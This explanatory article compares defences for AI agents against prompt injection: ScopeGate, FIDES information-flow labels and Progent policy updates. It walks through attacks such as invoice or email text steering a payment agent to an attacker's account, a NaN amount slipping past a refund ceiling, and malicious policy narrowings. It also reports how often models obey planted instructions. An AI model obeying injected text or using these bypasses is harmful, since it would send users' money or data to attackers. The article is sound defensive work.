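Stripe's own servers, which the audit did not cover, do more to restrict agents than its toolkit does. As of December 2026, developers can tag an API key as belonging to an agent. By default, a person must then approve refunds, payouts and outbound payments made with that key, according to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*. An administrator can make a rule depend on the amount or have it block an action. Administrators can also add a rule for bank account changes, but that document does not list one among the defaults, even though Stripe's *API keys* says the defaults cover "account configuration changes". A shop worried about its payout account should probably add the rule itself.

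Stripe's MCP server shows why a list of allowed tools is too coarse to serve as authorization. Its stripe_api_write tool can create both refunds and customers. According to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a person must confirm a refund but not a new customer, so the need for confirmation depends on the action inside the call. The same documentation marks send_money as needing confirmation but does not mark setup_recipient, which sets up the account that will receive the money. A person still reviews the payment, but by then the attacker's account may look like an established recipient.

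### ScopeGate's five stages

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a gate between the model and its tools. It receives the tool's name, the arguments and some trusted context, and returns "allow" or "deny". No language model takes part in the decision. Suppose the shop's policy covers two tools. It allows update_payout_account only for the account acct_MERCHANT_001 and limits issue_refund to 500 euros.

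The scope stage checks only whether the policy covers the tool. The policy covers update_payout_account, so the attacker's call passes, as does a valid call that sets the account to acct_MERCHANT_001. A call to a misspelled tool name, or to a tool the model discovered for itself, would fail this check.

The next stage compares the arguments with lists of allowed values, a check the three libraries lack. The attacker's account is not on the list, so ScopeGate denies the call and the tool never runs. The valid call continues.

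The money stage applies only to tools that pay or refund, so the valid call skips it. A refund of 120 euros would pass this stage, but one of 700 euros would not.

The idempotency stage guards against repeated requests. An idempotency key is an identifier attached to a request so that the receiving service can recognize a second copy and ignore it. The key must come from the trusted context. ScopeGate's published algorithm checks only that a key is present, so the payment service has to detect any repeat.

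The last step is default deny. The gate allows a call only if it has passed every check, and any error inside the gate counts as a denial. The valid call has passed, so the tool runs. But with only one account on the list, the agent can only set the payout account to what it should already be. It can no longer move the shop to a new bank, and the shop may want that restriction.

The default is less strict for arguments than for tools. ScopeGate denies any tool the policy omits, but it compares an argument with a list only if the operator has written one. If the shop restricts the refund amount but forgets to restrict the destination, any destination will pass.

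An earlier prototype of ScopeGate had an easily reproduced bug in the money stage, which denied a payment only if the amount was greater than the ceiling. Computers represent some invalid results as NaN, short for "not a number", and every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. A payment of NaN euros therefore passed the check against a ceiling of 500. A check that only lists reasons to refuse will allow anything its author did not think of. The current version instead requires the amount to be a finite number between zero and the ceiling, so it rejects NaN.

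### Keeping the policy away from the model

The planted email can change the account in the proposed call, but not the list of approved accounts that ScopeGate checks it against. The protection depends on this, because if the model could add accounts to the list, an email that got it to propose acct_ATTACKER_999 could also get it to approve that account.

Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from any model's output, directly or indirectly. This applies to writing the policy, loading it at the start of a session and refreshing it. The policy must also stay fixed for the whole conversation. With these requirements in place, ScopeGate's handling of a bad call does not depend on why a model proposed it. ScopeGate treats a model misled by an email the same way as one trained to misbehave when it encounters a secret phrase.

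If a company uses a language model to extract account numbers from invoices and saves them in its supplier database, a list drawn from that database breaks the rule, even though the payment agent never touched the list. ScopeGate's code cannot detect this, because an account number doesn't show how it got into the database.

A fixed list also blocks some legitimate requests. If the finance manager tells the agent to use a new account, ScopeGate refuses until somebody updates the policy and starts a new conversation. AGENTCAP, the token-based system from Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, instead records which sources supplied each value and rejects a protected argument if only untrusted content supports it. An account number that the manager typed into the task could therefore pass without being on any list. But a trusted source can also supply a value that nobody approved for this purpose.

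### What the tests can support

One test in the audit measured how often models propose unauthorized calls. The planted text presented the dangerous action as a step needed to finish the user's task. The attack success rate was the share of trials in which the model issued an unauthorized call or produced a secret marker that proved the attack had worked. The tools were in a sandbox, so the rate measures attempts rather than completed thefts.

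The mean rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models that a company might use for high-volume work, and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. Paying for a better model seems to help, but both groups varied widely and the comparison of means has no confidence interval. GPT-4o-mini, an old model by late 2026, attempted the action every time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. Framing also mattered. Gemma 3 12B never complied with a crude version of the attack, but complied in 57% of trials when the action looked like part of the task.

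*INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark that tested 19 models, found a similar weakness. A model acting as judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as prerequisites for the task and carried them out alongside the requested work. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who looks only at the finished task could easily miss the attack.

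Average rates are a poor guide to any particular deployment. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, attempted the unauthorized action in 4% of trials in the Spanish version of the general test, but it attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten trials of a Spanish scenario about a card-security procedure.

ScopeGate denied those ten calls and every other unauthorized call in the tests:

| Test | Result |
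|---|---|
| 48 prepared attempts to get past the gate | 0 allowed |
| 40 rounds against a model that saw the reasons for each denial | 0 of 29 unauthorized attempts allowed |
| 10 legitimate calls | 0 denied |

The 48 attempts included changes of case, invisible characters, lookalike letters, wrong data types and missing idempotency keys. Most of these are unlikely to get past an exact comparison, because an altered account number is not on the list. They still help find mistakes in the code, and they exposed the NaN bug, which Mellafe Zuvic fixed before the final count.

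In the 40-round test, the attacker was the model GLM-5.2. Nine of its other proposals were malformed and two were harmless calls, which ScopeGate allowed. No attack succeeded, which is encouraging, but the test covered only one attacker with a small budget. Repeating an attack also adds little evidence, because ScopeGate always gives the same answer to the same call under the same policy. Latam-GPT's ten attempts to pay acct_ATTACKER_999 therefore amount to roughly one test of the gate, though they do provide information about Latam-GPT.

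Ten legitimate calls are too few to show that ScopeGate rarely refuses one. Even if the ten were a random sample, allowing all of them would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a gate that refuses up to 26% of legitimate calls. Other defences differ widely in how many legitimate tasks they let an agent complete. Qin and colleagues ran three of them on the same 50 legitimate tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, and the agent completed 76% with AIRGuard, 52% with ARGUS and 42% with MELON.

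Mellafe Zuvic alone wrote the gate, the attacks on it and the benchmark of model behaviour, and all the payments were mock ones. These tests are good enough evidence for the claims about LangChain and LlamaIndex, which anyone can check by running the published code, but much weaker evidence that ScopeGate would work in a real company. ScopeGate's guarantee covers only the calls that pass through it, and some of a company's software might reach the payment service another way.

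### A payment agent behind ScopeGate

ScopeGate prevents an instruction injected into an invoice from making the company's payment agent send money to an account that is not on the list. The instruction can still make the agent pay the wrong approved supplier or a disputed bill.

ScopeGate does less to prevent misapplied authority than the paper's subtitle, which mentions confused deputies, might suggest. The published algorithm uses the trusted context only to look for an idempotency key and doesn't check who made the request. If a trainee with no right to pay suppliers asks the agent to pay an approved one, ScopeGate allows the payment. To prevent this, the company would have to load a separate policy for each user.

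The agent can still act on a wrong belief if the payment it requests uses approved values. If it pays an invoice that the company already settled last week, the idempotency key prevents the duplicate only if both requests carry the same key. If it tries to move money out of the reserve fund to pay on time, the transfer fails if the policy omits it, but succeeds if the company listed it for some other purpose. Even a hundred correct payments cannot raise the agent's limit during a conversation, although an operator can raise it between conversations for good or bad reasons. The limit applies to each payment separately, so twenty payments of 490 euros pass under a limit of 500.

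Somebody also has to maintain the list. When a supplier really does change banks, ScopeGate blocks every payment to the new account until a person adds it. That person will often learn of the change from an email, and may be no better able than the agent to tell whether it is genuine. Calling the supplier on a number the company already had would be a sensible precaution. If the person adds a fraudulent account, ScopeGate will approve payments to it, and so will three reviewing agents that consult the same list.

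## An email that tries to send email: tracking where evidence came from

ScopeGate can compare an account number with an approved list, but it has no record of how the number reached the agent. Information-flow control keeps such a record. Software labels each piece of data, updates the labels as programs copy and combine the data, and checks them before an action takes effect. The method goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1976 work. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language-model agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

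In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about the progress of Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. An attacker has sent the user an email containing an instruction to send the top email in the mailbox to the attacker's address. Software that looks for suspicious wording might catch this instruction, but isn't guaranteed to. FIDES is meant to stop the outgoing message even if the model obeys the attacker.

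### Two labels for every email

An integrity label records whether an outsider could have written or altered the data, and is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label records who may read the data. In FIDES, an email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients.

When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔. Anything that draws on an untrusted source is untrusted, and only people who could read both sources may read the result:

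T ⊔ U = U

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The labels have to form a lattice. Here that means they are ordered from less to more restrictive, and any two labels have a join, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. The software can therefore always compute one label for a mixture, regardless of the order in which it adds the parts.

Suppose the inbox holds three recent emails. Two are progress reports from colleagues, Ana and Ben, each copied to the manager. The mail system can verify both senders, so we'll treat their emails as trusted. The third email is from the attacker. The table shows the label on the agent's context (all the text the model is working from) as each item arrives.

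| Text added to the context | Integrity | Who may read everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Ana's report | Trusted | User, Ana, manager |
| Ben's report | Trusted | User, manager |
| The attacker's email | Untrusted | User |

The model now generates a tool call that would forward the top email to the attacker. FIDES cannot determine which parts of the context influenced this call, so it labels the call and all its arguments untrusted and readable only by the user, the same as the whole context.

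In the tests by Costa and colleagues, the gate allowed an outgoing email on either of two grounds:

- every recipient may already read the content, and the content includes no untrusted link, since opening a link can carry data to whoever runs the site; or
- the model chose the call in a trusted context, so no outsider's text could have prompted the disclosure.

The gate blocks the message to the attacker because the attacker is not a permitted reader and the context is untrusted. It would also block sending the summary to the manager, which would have passed both checks before the attacker's email arrived. That email made the context untrusted, and because the manager was not one of its recipients, the manager is no longer a permitted reader.

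The gate gives the same result whether the model believed the attacker's email, recognized it as an attack or ignored it. The result depends only on the email having been in the context when the model chose the action, where it could have influenced the choice.

### Keeping the email away from the planner

An agent is not much use if it can't send a summary after reading one stranger's email. FIDES deals with this by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next tool call. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label stricter, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the software fills in the contents just before the call.

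Somebody still has to read the emails to summarize them. FIDES gives this job to a quarantined model, a second language model with no tools, an arrangement that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The task then takes three calls:

1. The planner calls read_emails, and the software stores the emails in #read_emails_0.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarize #read_emails_0, and the software stores the answer in #query_llm_0.
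3. The planner calls send_email with the manager's address and #query_llm_0 as the message.

The planner's context remains trusted throughout, so the gate allows the third call even though the summary is labeled untrusted. The user asked for the summary to go to the manager, and no outsider's text affected the choice of recipient. Even if the quarantined model follows the attacker's instructions, it cannot send anything.

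The agent can still write a bad summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing instructions to write an empty summary, which the agent would then send to the manager. A stricter rule could require the message to be trusted too, but then the agent would need an exception to send any summary of untrusted email.

### When the next step depends on the data

The summary is what Costa and colleagues call a data-independent task. A single sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the emails contain. If D is the set of possible inboxes and S(d) is the set of call sequences that complete the task for inbox d, the task is data-independent when at least one sequence belongs to every S(d):

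⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

A task is data-dependent if no such sequence exists. For example, a user might ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The correct calls depend on what the emails say, so the planner needs some information about them. If it opens the variable and reads the emails, its context becomes untrusted and the gate blocks the calendar event.

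FIDES lets the planner query the quarantined model with a fixed set of allowed answers. Here the query checks whether there is a meeting request, and the software forces the output to be true or false. FIDES adds this format to the data's label. A policy can then accept a true-or-false answer from an untrusted source while rejecting free text, because an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into one bit. If the answer is true, the planner has the quarantined model put the meeting details into another variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool.

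A one-bit answer can still determine what the agent does. In one travel task, the user wants the agent to book a hotel if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the reviews and answers true or false. Anyone who can plant text in a review can try to change that answer and cause a booking. The fixed format limits the attacker to the options the planner has offered, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

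Other tasks cannot be reduced to a few options. If the user asks the agent to carry out whatever is on a to-do list, the text of the list is the instruction. The agent has to follow the list to be useful, but a gate that treats the list as untrusted has to block the actions it calls for.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that places agents in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. They used 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals, and paired each task with every attack goal in the same setting. The attacker knew which tools were available and planted instructions to call them. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

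Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic GPT-4o planner that puts every tool result straight into the model's context. Without the same checks, 21 succeeded against FIDES, because its planner could still open variables and follow instructions it found in them. With checks on, no attacks succeeded against either planner. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was a real injection.

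The perfect score depends on the labels. AgentDojo doesn't provide any, so Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a fair way to test whether the gate enforces its policy, but a company doesn't know in advance where attackers will plant text.

The next table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking, averaged over the four settings. The models were current in early 2025, and o1 was an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

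| Planner | Policy checks | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES | Off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Basic | On | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES | On | 50.0% | 60.8% |

With checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1. With checks off, handling variables lowered o1's completion rate by about 6 points (Costa and colleagues give 6.3%) and GPT-4o's by almost 24, because GPT-4o often mixed up variable names or failed to use the quarantined model. More recent models would probably lose less.

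A company that now runs an unprotected agent would care more about the drop from 84% to 61% with o1. Much of that loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. About 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks are data-dependent, compared with 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks. FIDES did worse than the basic planner under the same checks only in travel, where it scored 41% with GPT-4o and the planner scored 73%. Many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so hiding the data brought little benefit.

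Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to comparing a protected agent that works alone with an unprotected one. They argue that in practice a person has to approve the unprotected agent's consequential actions, so the comparison should include that work. On AgentDojo, even simple label tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

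### Labels that spread too far

FIDES's rule for model output is safe but crude. If a model reads ten documents and uses only one, its answer still gets the labels of all ten. After enough steps, nearly everything is labeled untrusted and almost nobody is allowed to read it, a problem known as label creep.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the crude rule is wrong. In calls to language models in open-source programs, 12–14% of the inputs inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output. Sightline tries to identify such inputs from the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one part of a text to another, and then removes their labels from the output.

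On 120 AgentDojo steps by an agent using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the real influences. None of the 34 attack calls passed a FIDES-style policy. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small and the guarantee is weaker than FIDES's. Xu and colleagues prove that low attention to an input does not rule out its influence. They can therefore only limit the average error on calls that resemble their calibration data, and an attacker has good reason to write text that differs from that data.

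Another approach is to divide the work so that a strict label affects only part of it. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a main agent hands untrusted data to a sub-agent. Once the sub-agent reads the data, its label becomes stricter, but it can still call any tool that label permits. The main agent's label doesn't change. With policies enforced, this design completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL, a 2025 system in which the plan cannot depend on what tools return.

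One drawback of splitting work among agents is that agents that relay messages pick up the labels of everything they pass on. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks of 20 tool calls shared among five agents. They measured the share of calls that introduced a high-sensitivity label or ran under one, since a gate might block those calls. With four sensitive tools, this share was about 5 percentage points higher when all messages went through a central agent than when agents that needed each other's results could talk directly. It was about 4 points higher in a hierarchy and 3 in a ring.

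Adding agents reduced the spread of labels because each agent had a separate context, but it also added connections to monitor. If every agent can talk to every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the spread. Even with the best arrangement, labels spread to calls that a company might want to allow. The simulation used no language models, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

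### Influence that the labels miss

Labels can also fail to spread far enough. Costa and colleagues prove that their method can enforce explicit secrecy, which covers secret data that the agent puts into a call but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. If the agent creates a calendar event only when an email contains a meeting request, anyone who sees the new event learns something about the email. To prevent this, the gate would have to enforce noninterference, a stricter standard. In practice, an agent that had read anything secret could then use almost no tools with publicly visible effects.

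In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 400 scenarios. In half of them, untrusted content reached or influenced a sensitive tool call. A detector modelled on FIDES missed 92 of these 200 cases and raised 106 false alarms. Their tool, NeuroTaint, missed 13 and raised 16 false alarms. NeuroTaint compares meanings as well as words, and asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call without the suspect text.

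These figures are less damaging to FIDES than they look, because the test used a detector that looked for known paths from one tool to another, not the full system. The full system gives an untrusted label to everything the model writes after reading untrusted text, so a paraphrase keeps the label. NeuroTaint also can't prevent a bad payment, only explain it afterward, because it examines logs after the agent has acted.

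One of the scenarios does raise a real difficulty. An agent saves a confidential financial forecast to its memory, then retrieves it in a later session and puts it in a report. FIDES's formal model assigns labels to stored data, but this helps only if the software saves the labels along with the data. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that stores each file's label in the file system, so the label outlasts both the command and the session. Somebody still has to choose the default label for files that don't have one.

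### Who may lift a label

A join never makes a label less strict, so useful systems need exceptions. Endorsement means treating selected untrusted data as trusted, and declassification means letting selected private data reach new readers.

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent that is given the labels and policies and can ask the user to endorse data. Suppose a harmless email lists ten jobs, each of which needs a trusted context. Instead of approving ten separate calls, the user can endorse the email once, and the agent can then do all ten jobs. Working alone on AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions overall.

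No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that broke the policy in attack-free runs and assumed that a person would approve them, so they measured how often the agent would interrupt someone but not how well that person would decide. If the seventh job in the email is a planted payment and the user only skims the list, a single click authorizes it. Endorsement makes permission depend on belief again, because the user's judgement that the email is genuine authorizes every job in it.

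Prudentia deliberately offers no similar shortcut for declassification, because whether to reveal private data depends so much on the situation. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so it cannot reply to Marco without approval. The request for approval can name the people who would gain access, so Alex has something specific to judge. Detecting malicious text would not have helped here, because no attacker is involved.

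A rule can also make the exception in advance. Microsoft and GitHub have added labels to the server that connects agents to GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. The server labels text from public repositories as untrusted and text from private ones as trusted. This is convenient, but employees sometimes copy text from public pages into private repositories, where it would be wrongly labelled as trusted. Checking the author's identity doesn't solve the problem either, because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, a verified origin does not make the contents safe or correct. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) use an isolated language model to decide whether a text reveals protected records, so part of their gate again depends on a model's judgement.

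Microsoft's versions of these tools are experimental, including FIDES in its Agent Framework and the support in GitHub's command-line coding agent, which covers only some tools.

### Paying an invoice with labels

Suppose the finance manager asks the company's payment agent to pay an electricity bill that arrived by email. FIDES hides the invoice from the planner, and the quarantined model extracts the amount and the account number into variables. The planner then calls send_money with those variables. Because the planner never receives the invoice's text, a note in the invoice cannot make it start a second payment.

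The note can still change the account number. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the rule for send_money checked whether the model had chosen the call in a trusted context, but not the labels on the arguments. That rule would allow a payment to whatever account the quarantined model extracted, including an attacker's. FIDES also supports rules that require a trusted recipient. Such a rule would stop the fraud but also block payment of the genuine invoice, unless the account number came from a trusted supplier file or somebody endorsed the number.

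The user's own messages count as trusted, so a trainee with no right to pay suppliers can order a payment unless another check stops it. The agent can also move money out of the reserve fund on its own initiative if it has the tool and has read nothing untrusted. Twenty payments of 490 euros pass as easily as one. A hundred correct payments do not change the label on the next invoice, but someone may mark the supplier's emails as trusted because of them, which would let the agent do more.

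Labels also don't protect against mistakes about trusted data. In one AgentDojo banking task, the user wanted the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions as untrusted, but the planner could see the dates and amounts. It decided one large amount was suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The gate allowed this because nothing untrusted had influenced the choice. The gate would also let the payment agent settle a bill twice because of a mistake in the company's ledger, or pay an old account that three reviewing agents had confirmed from the same outdated supplier file.

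## A policy that evidence can narrow but not widen

An agent protected by FIDES cannot carry out a to-do list that arrives in an untrusted email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) handles such tasks by having a language model rewrite the agent's policy as new information comes in. The 2026 revision adds software outside the model that checks whether each new policy permits anything the old one did not. If it does, the change needs approval. Otherwise it takes effect at once.

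### A to-do list, step by step

A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool when the call's arguments meet certain conditions. The gate checks each call the agent proposes without using a language model. It goes through the rules for that tool in order of priority and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, the gate blocks the call and, by default, returns the reason to the agent so that it can try something else.

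In the paper's running example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list from an email. The table shows how the policy changes.

| What happens | What the model proposes | Verdict on the change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | A first policy that lets the agent read the email | None, as there is no earlier policy | The user, or automatic acceptance |
| The agent reads the list, which calls for more tools | Adding those tools | Expansion | The approver |
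| The agent learns who should get a Slack message | Allowing messages only to that person | Narrowing | Nobody, as the change is automatic |
| Planted text asks the agent to send an email | Adding send_email | Expansion | The approver, who should refuse |

The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent has read anything else. After each tool call, the model decides whether the call could matter to the policy, without seeing what the tool returned. If it could, the model sees the result and writes a new version of the policy. This is the step where a planted instruction can influence the policy.

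### How a solver compares two policies

The verdicts come from an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories".) Write P for the current policy and P′ for the proposed one. The question for the solver is whether there is a tool call c such that

P′ allows c and P does not allow c

If there is no such call, the update is a narrowing. If there is one, it is an expansion.

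Suppose a payment agent may send up to 500 euros to supplier A or supplier B. A new policy that allows up to 200 euros to A narrows the old one. A policy that allows up to 200 euros to A or C expands it, even though the limit is lower and B is no longer allowed, because the old policy would have blocked any payment to C.

The paper's informal overview leaves out updates like this one, which add some calls and remove others. The formal test sends them to the approver. This is right, because otherwise an attacker could hide one new payee among a dozen new restrictions. But refusing a mixed update also discards its restrictions, so in this example the agent could still pay B. A gate could avoid this by keeping only the calls that both policies allow, which never widens the policy.

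The comparison is decidable, meaning that a procedure can always settle it, because the rules are simple. A condition can compare a number with a limit, check whether a value is in a list, match text against a pattern, or combine such tests with "and", "or" and "not". It cannot run a loop or call a model. Comparing two policies therefore takes a finite number of checks on whether one range, list or pattern lies inside another. No procedure can do the same for arbitrary programs. A policy in ordinary English, such as "pay only reasonable bills", doesn't define a set of permitted calls. A solver can still run out of time on complicated text patterns, in which case the safe response is to treat the update as an expansion.

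Amazon Web Services has used the same method on permissions for its cloud services. Its tool Zelkova, described by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, translates access policies into a solver's language and compares what they allow. Simpler rules make a solver unnecessary. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) automatically accepts an update if every old restriction stays the same or becomes tighter. It checks this using a few fixed patterns, such as a shorter list of allowed values. All other updates go to the owner, probably including some harmless narrowings that the patterns don't cover.

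### Monotonic confinement

Shi and colleagues call Progent's guarantee monotonic confinement. Let A be the set of calls that the last approved policy allows, and let P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ be the sets allowed after each later update that nobody had to approve. Each set lies inside the one before it, so

Pₙ ⊆ … ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ A

The agent therefore cannot make a call outside A, no matter how many updates the model writes or what it has read, even if the model is gullible or malicious. This guarantee requires every call to pass through the gate. Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its external tools, but it then doesn't check calls to tools built into the agent.

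A is an upper limit until the next approval, which can raise it. If the limit were fixed at grant time, even the approver couldn't raise it later.

### The results, and what produced them

On AgentDojo, an agent with no defence carried out the attacker's task in 39.9% of attacks. With Progent it did so in 1.0%, and it still completed about as many of the user's tasks. In ASB, a benchmark where the attacker can also add a malicious tool to the agent's toolset, an attack succeeds if the agent calls that tool to do what the attacker wants. Progent reduced the success rate of these attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules reduced the rate to zero.

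In both headline tests, Progent automatically approved every expansion, a setting Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The solver check therefore cannot have contributed to the 1.0% or the 3.9%, because any expansion it flagged still took effect. The low figures are evidence that GPT-4o, the model in most of the experiments, usually wrote sensible policies.

The next table compares four settings on AgentDojo.

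| Setting | Narrowings | Expansions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy stays fixed | None | None | 2.5% |
| Deny all | Automatic | Refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Approve all | Automatic | Accepted | 1.0% |
| Human review | Automatic | A person decides, and also checks the first policy | 0% |

The first policy provides most of the protection, reducing attack success from 39.9% to 2.5% on its own. Approving every update reduces it further, because the narrowings remove more dangerous calls than the expansions add. Refusing the expansions improves security only slightly more on this benchmark.

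Approving all updates also let the agent complete more tasks than keeping the first policy fixed. Denying all expansions blocks any task that turns out to need a new permission, such as the to-do list, which the agent could read but not carry out. Human review can let the agent complete those tasks, but it takes someone's time. The 0% also depends on the favourable assumption that the reviewer has strong security awareness, would never allow send_money without restricting the recipient, and would reject a malicious address.

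Only 6% of policy updates in these tests were expansions, so a person would have had few to review. The share could be higher in other work, such as tasks that force the agent to change its plan along the way, because each change may require new permissions. *ROPE* (2026), a study of another defence against prompt injection, includes tests on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark with tasks of this kind.

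Shi and colleagues also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward the wrong hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could mislead a person just as easily. That's reasonable, but Progent also could not have stopped these attacks, because the agent is allowed to book either hotel.

### Does the solver answer the critics?

The first version of Progent had no such check on updates. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, objected that its safety depended on the model filtering malicious instructions out of tool outputs. If the model failed, an update could loosen the policy unnoticed. They recommended that a separate model, isolated from the agent's own, evaluate the updates.

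The solver check resolves this objection if the approver refuses bad expansions. A planted instruction may lead the model to propose giving the agent send_email, but the solver still classifies the change as an expansion, so the agent doesn't get the permission without approval. This protects better than a second model would, since an attacker might fool that one too.

If the software approves everything, the objection stands, because safety again depends on the model ignoring the planted text. Shi and colleagues tested this case with attacks aimed at the update step, including a planted instruction to "allow all tools". Attack success rose only marginally, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) puts the range they reported at roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. So the model filters planted instructions quite well, but it isn't guaranteed to.

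The solver also lets through every narrowing, including a malicious one. Suppose the current policy allows payments to anyone, and an invoice contains an attacker's account number. The model updates the policy to allow payments only to that account. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect without approval, and the agent can now pay only the attacker. Monotonic confinement still holds, because the old policy already allowed that payment.

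Shi and colleagues have a similar banking example in which narrowing does protect the user. The agent must send money to Apple, and the policy at first lets it pay any recipient. The agent then looks up Apple's account with a tool that consults a trusted source, and the policy narrows to allow payment only to that account. The solver treats the two cases the same. They differ in where the account number came from, which Progent's rules, unlike FIDES's labels, do not record.

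A malicious narrowing can also stop the agent from working. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies policies that an agent learns and keeps in memory, and measures lost legitimate tasks separately from successful injections. An attacker who gets a bad restriction into such a policy can make the agent refuse ordinary requests without getting past the defence. In Progent, undoing the restriction would count as an expansion, so somebody would have to approve it.

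### May a model write the first policy?

Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate keeps model output out of its policy at every stage, including the first draft, so that one injection cannot corrupt both the call and the policy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise warns that if a model writes its own policy, a manipulated prompt could lead it to give itself more authority.

This is a good argument against letting the model widen its policy after reading a stranger's email. It is weaker against Progent's first draft, which the model writes before it reads any email. An attacker can't influence that draft as long as they haven't tampered with the user's request or the tool descriptions. *Sapien* (2026) relies on the same separation, showing its policy-writing model only the request and the tool descriptions.

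Both inputs can be contaminated in practice. Users paste text from other people into their requests, and whoever makes a malicious tool also writes its description. In the ASB tests, the policy-writing model had to choose among tools that included the attacker's. A model with a hidden backdoor could also write a bad policy from clean inputs. *Sapien* explicitly assumes that this doesn't happen, an assumption Mellafe Zuvic doesn't need.

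Models also make mistakes without any attacker. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) had a model translate written access policies into code in a single attempt. For 62.5% of the policies that were supposed to deny something, the denial rule was wrong, often because the model had left it out. The code still compiled. A missing denial would do less damage in Progent, which blocks anything that no rule allows. But the model also left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that had one, which gave access to people who shouldn't have had it. An omission like that would be just as dangerous in Progent, and the solver wouldn't detect it in the first policy, because it compares each policy with the previous one.

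ScopeGate's rule has a practical drawback, since an operator cannot write a separate policy for every request. A general policy for an office assistant has to allow email, payments and file sharing, because each is necessary for some requests. A model that reads the current request can rule out most of those actions. With Progent's fixed first policy, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, which is too many for a guarantee but much better than 39.9%.

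The two positions are compatible if people write the outer limit and a model may only tighten it. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) built a system in which a model may interpret the user's request, but the result can only narrow a fixed policy. For example, if an agent has standing permission to read and export records but the user asks only for a summary, the system hides the export tool for that request. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) likewise lets the owner's policy grant permission and the agent's policy only restrict it.

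A model that misreads the request can then, at worst, leave the standing permissions in place. Zhu and Wang's tests show that such misreadings still matter. No unsafe action ran to completion in their end-to-end trials, but the system accepted more authority than the request justified at rates of 9% to 27%. All of these cases were drafts that it had not carried out. A stricter check eliminated them, but the system then completed substantially fewer tasks.

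Progent can work this way too. Developers can write general rules, such as a ban on deleting databases, that the model's updates don't change. The AgentDojo test had no such rules for sensitive tools. A company that handles money should probably write these rules itself and let the model draft the rest.
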